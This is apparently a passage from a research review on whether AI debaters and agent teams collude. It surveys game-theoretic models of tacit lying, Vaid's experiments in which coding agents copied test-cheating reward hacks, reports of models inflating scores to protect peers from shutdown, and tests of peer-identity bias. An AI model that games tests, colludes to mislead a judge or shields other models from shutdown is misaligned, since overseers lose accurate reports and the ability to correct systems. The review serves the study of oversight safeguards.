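Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which one debater wins whatever the other loses. Suppose Alice and Bob have each made a flawed claim, and each has noticed the other's flaw. Each can expose the other's flaw or keep quiet, and the judge marks down a debater whose flaw is exposed. The table gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's.

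| | Bob exposes | Bob keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Alice exposes | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| Alice keeps quiet | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so no outcome is better for both debaters than any other. If they agreed to stay silent, each would get 0, the same as if they exposed each other, and either could get +1 by breaking the agreement. Each debater does better by exposing the flaw, whatever the other does.

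In many games, players who meet repeatedly can trade favours, but Irving and colleagues point out that repetition does not change the best way to play debate. If the two debaters' payoffs sum to zero in every debate, they also sum to zero over a series, so any favour that leaves one debater better off over the series leaves the other worse off by the same amount.

This argument doesn't cover shared errors, because neither debater can expose a flaw that both have missed. It also depends on having only two debaters, since two out of three can gain by making the third lose, even if the total reward is fixed. And it assumes the agents already play well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore requires that both debaters be honest when each is playing its best response to the other, and that training be able to reach that point with realistic computing power.

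### Consensus bonuses, outside goals and unpaid roles

A small change to the rewards can make silence worthwhile. Suppose the designer gives each debater 2 points if neither exposes a flaw, to save the judge's time. A debater that breaks the silence then gets only 1 point. Mutual exposure is also still stable, because if only one debater switches to silence, its score drops from 0 to −1. Which outcome occurs depends on what each debater expects the other to do, and they don't need to communicate to reach either one. Kovařík and Carey (2019) warn in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that debaters without zero-sum rewards have an incentive to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy.

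Irving and colleagues reject rewarding both debaters for honesty, though it sounds safer, because nobody can define honesty in advance well enough to score it. Under such a reward, the agents could make statements that are consistent with each other but all false.

Goals outside the debate can have the same effect, even if they are weak. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models agents that know which of two answers is right and a human who does not. The agents name their answers in turn, each hearing the ones before, and then present evidence. The human ends up choosing the answer with more supporters. A tie goes to the right answer, on the assumption that the truth is slightly easier to support. One randomly chosen supporter of the winning answer earns a reward of 1. Each agent also very slightly prefers that the human be wrong.

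With three agents, all of them name the wrong answer, as one can see by working backwards:

1. If the first two agents disagree, the third decides the outcome and has a one-in-two chance of the reward either way. Its slight preference tips it towards the wrong answer.
2. The second agent can foresee this. If the first agent names the right answer, the second does best by naming the wrong one, because the third will then join it. If the first names the wrong answer, the second joins in.
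3. The first agent would therefore be alone if it told the truth, and would earn nothing. It names the wrong answer too.

With two agents, a tie favours the truth, so neither can win by being the only one to lie, and both name the right answer. Sornwanee proves that agents all lie when their number is odd and all tell the truth when it is even. If the truth is slightly harder to support and the agents slightly prefer the human to be right, the pattern reverses, and an even number of agents all name the wrong answer.

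The agents in this model coordinate tacitly, without making any agreement. The model is too simple to justify using an even number of debaters, because a designer would have to know which way the agents' preferences lean and which answer is easier to support. But it shows that competition for a prize can fail to protect the judge when agents also care, even slightly, about something else.

The zero-sum argument also barely applies to agents whose role is only an instruction, because a prompt that tells an agent to win does not reward it for winning. Dietrich's advocates abandoned their assigned sides when the facts supported the other side. Two advocates that drift to the same side may look as if they are colluding even when neither has anything to gain. In contrast, the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained on opposed rewards developed the opposite fault and learned to attack almost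 everything.

### Copied cheating without a plot

The largest recent study of agents leading one another into bad behavior used programming teams rather than debates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Each also had instructions not to cheat on the test, and to stop and explain if it could not finish the task properly.

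Team members could read a shared record of one another's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheating marked as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled "accepted", 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The cheating spread by contagion, and nothing in the results suggests that the agents coordinated it. Agents cheated about as often with a message from the cheater recommending the cheat (53 of 84) as without one (54 of 84). The label mattered much more. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, but only 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission and that the record also shows them how to cheat. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but Vaid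 gives more weight to the label experiments because written reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour. Searching transcripts for signs of collusion calls for the same caution.

Some agents cheated without being influenced by their teammates. In one experiment, 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked without it in teams with an empty record. Someone who saw only the finished work might have mistaken the agents' shared response to the instructions for collusion.

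An AI reviewer running on the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so sharing a model did not make it lenient. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated, although the record nearly always marked that cheat as rejected.

Vaid's agents were teammates, and none was assigned to oppose another. An opposing role might make an agent less willing to copy, but these experiments did not test that. The experiments also used only one kind of task, and in most of them the researcher planted the first cheat.

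Evidence from real deployments is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes misbehaviour that seems to have spread among agents through a message board. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

### Do models favour peers they recognise?

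An agent might also be lenient towards an opponent because it recognises it as another AI model. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) draws on experiments by Potter and colleagues in which models acted to protect other models from being shut down, sometimes by inflating their scores. The tendency was stronger when models recognised one another as peers, and weaker but still present when the peer was adversarial. This is a reason for concern whenever one model grades another, though a threatened shutdown is very different from a debate.

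In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) looked for favouritism in TRUST, the system that grades political statements. In its second round, each advocate sees the other two's scores, reasons and model names, and may revise its own scores. Dietrich measured how far each advocate's scores moved towards the average of the other two's, with model names visible or hidden, and ran the visible version twice.

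| Panel | Names visible | Names visible, separate run | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude advocates | 0.239 | 0.220 | 0.208 |
| Three Gemini advocates | 0.469 | 0.407 | 0.432 |
| Three GPT advocates | 0.653 | 0.644 | 0.566 |
| One of each | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.422 |

Hiding the names slightly reduced the movement in the same-model panels and slightly increased it in the mixed panel, but none of these effects was statistically significant. In the Gemini and mixed panels, hiding the names changed the result by less than the difference between the two runs with identical settings. An advocate may also move towards another's score because the other gave a good reason, rather than out of favouritism.

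When Dietrich hid the names only in the second round, the results barely changed. He argues that effects in opposite directions cancelled out, but the figures fit a simpler explanation, that names in that round had almost no influence. Advocates could also see a model name in the fact-checker's report, so he is still right to warn that a test that hides names in one place can miss the effect of names shown elsewhere.

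Very little of this evidence comes from debates. Vaid's agents wrote code, Potter's models faced a decision about a shutdown, and Dietrich's advocates graded statements with no reward for beating one another. None of these experiments tested whether debaters with opposed rewards would coordinate to mislead a judge.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Hiding agents' identities has the most direct support, but the evidence is for reducing conformity. When Choi and colleagues removed the identity labels that had biased agents towards one another's answers, accuracy stayed much the same. They explain that removing a label removes a distortion but adds no evidence about the answer. Hiding the labels did not seem to waste expertise. On medical questions, agents that could see the labels adopted a doctor persona's answer 52% of the time and a general assistant's 64% of the time, and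 hiding the labels cut both rates by a third. The two personas were about equally accurate, however, so hiding the identity of a real expert might waste more expertise.

A model can also sometimes tell which model wrote a text when names are removed. Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, removed the names from political analyses by four models and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which model had written each one. Claude was right 70% of the time without examples, compared with 25% for guessing, and 99.6% of the time after seeing 40 labelled examples. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than guessing without examples and reached only 39% with them. Dietrich suspects that Claude recognises its own style, but without examples it identified Gemini's texts (97%) more reliably than its own (79%). Having another program paraphrase each text might remove the identifying clues, but it could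 also change the argument. Dietrich asked Claude to identify the writers, so the experiment does not show that a debater would do so unprompted or would treat a recognised peer differently.

An auditor that does not see who made a claim cannot favour a debater by name, but it can still share the debaters' mistakes, as the Tribunal's auditor sometimes did. Anonymity would probably not have stopped the cheating in Vaid's experiments, because lone agents who saw a working cheat behaved the same whether or not they were told that it came from a teammate whose work had been accepted.

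Using different models only partly reduces shared errors, because strong models often make the same mistakes. It may do more to stop cheating from spreading between agents. When shown a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more often than it did alone. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites work by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In TRUST, the advocates' scores converged after a second round in 61% of cases when the panel mixed models, compared with 30% to 45% for same-model panels. Dietrich counts this convergence as a strength, although the system relies on disagreement.

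Researchers disagree most about separate rewards. Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the zero-sum rule in their newer protocol. Chen and colleagues, who favour collaborative debate, would instead reward both debaters for how much their messages reveal about the right answer. Calculating that reward requires knowing the right answer, which a supervisor of a stronger model often doesn't know. Designers who don't know it can only ask the agents to be helpful or let the judge decide what was helpful, and a reward that both debaters can earn by pleasing the judge brings back the incentive to collude. For training, opposed rewards look like the better protection against collusion, although they don't stop a debater from misleading the judge on its own.

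Irving and colleagues also suggest using a new pair of agents for each step of a debate, so that no agent has a reason to defend a lie told earlier. The judge would then have to score individual statements, which may be much harder than choosing a winner. Vaid's results give some support to using new agents. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

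An honest dissenter can help too, if it warns the team early enough. In Vaid's experiments, cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when a warning in the team chat named the faulty test and the rule. In a separate comparison, 20% of warned agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, and 82% cheated when the record had already marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends warning the team before the system accepts any work and basing acceptance on tests the agents cannot see.
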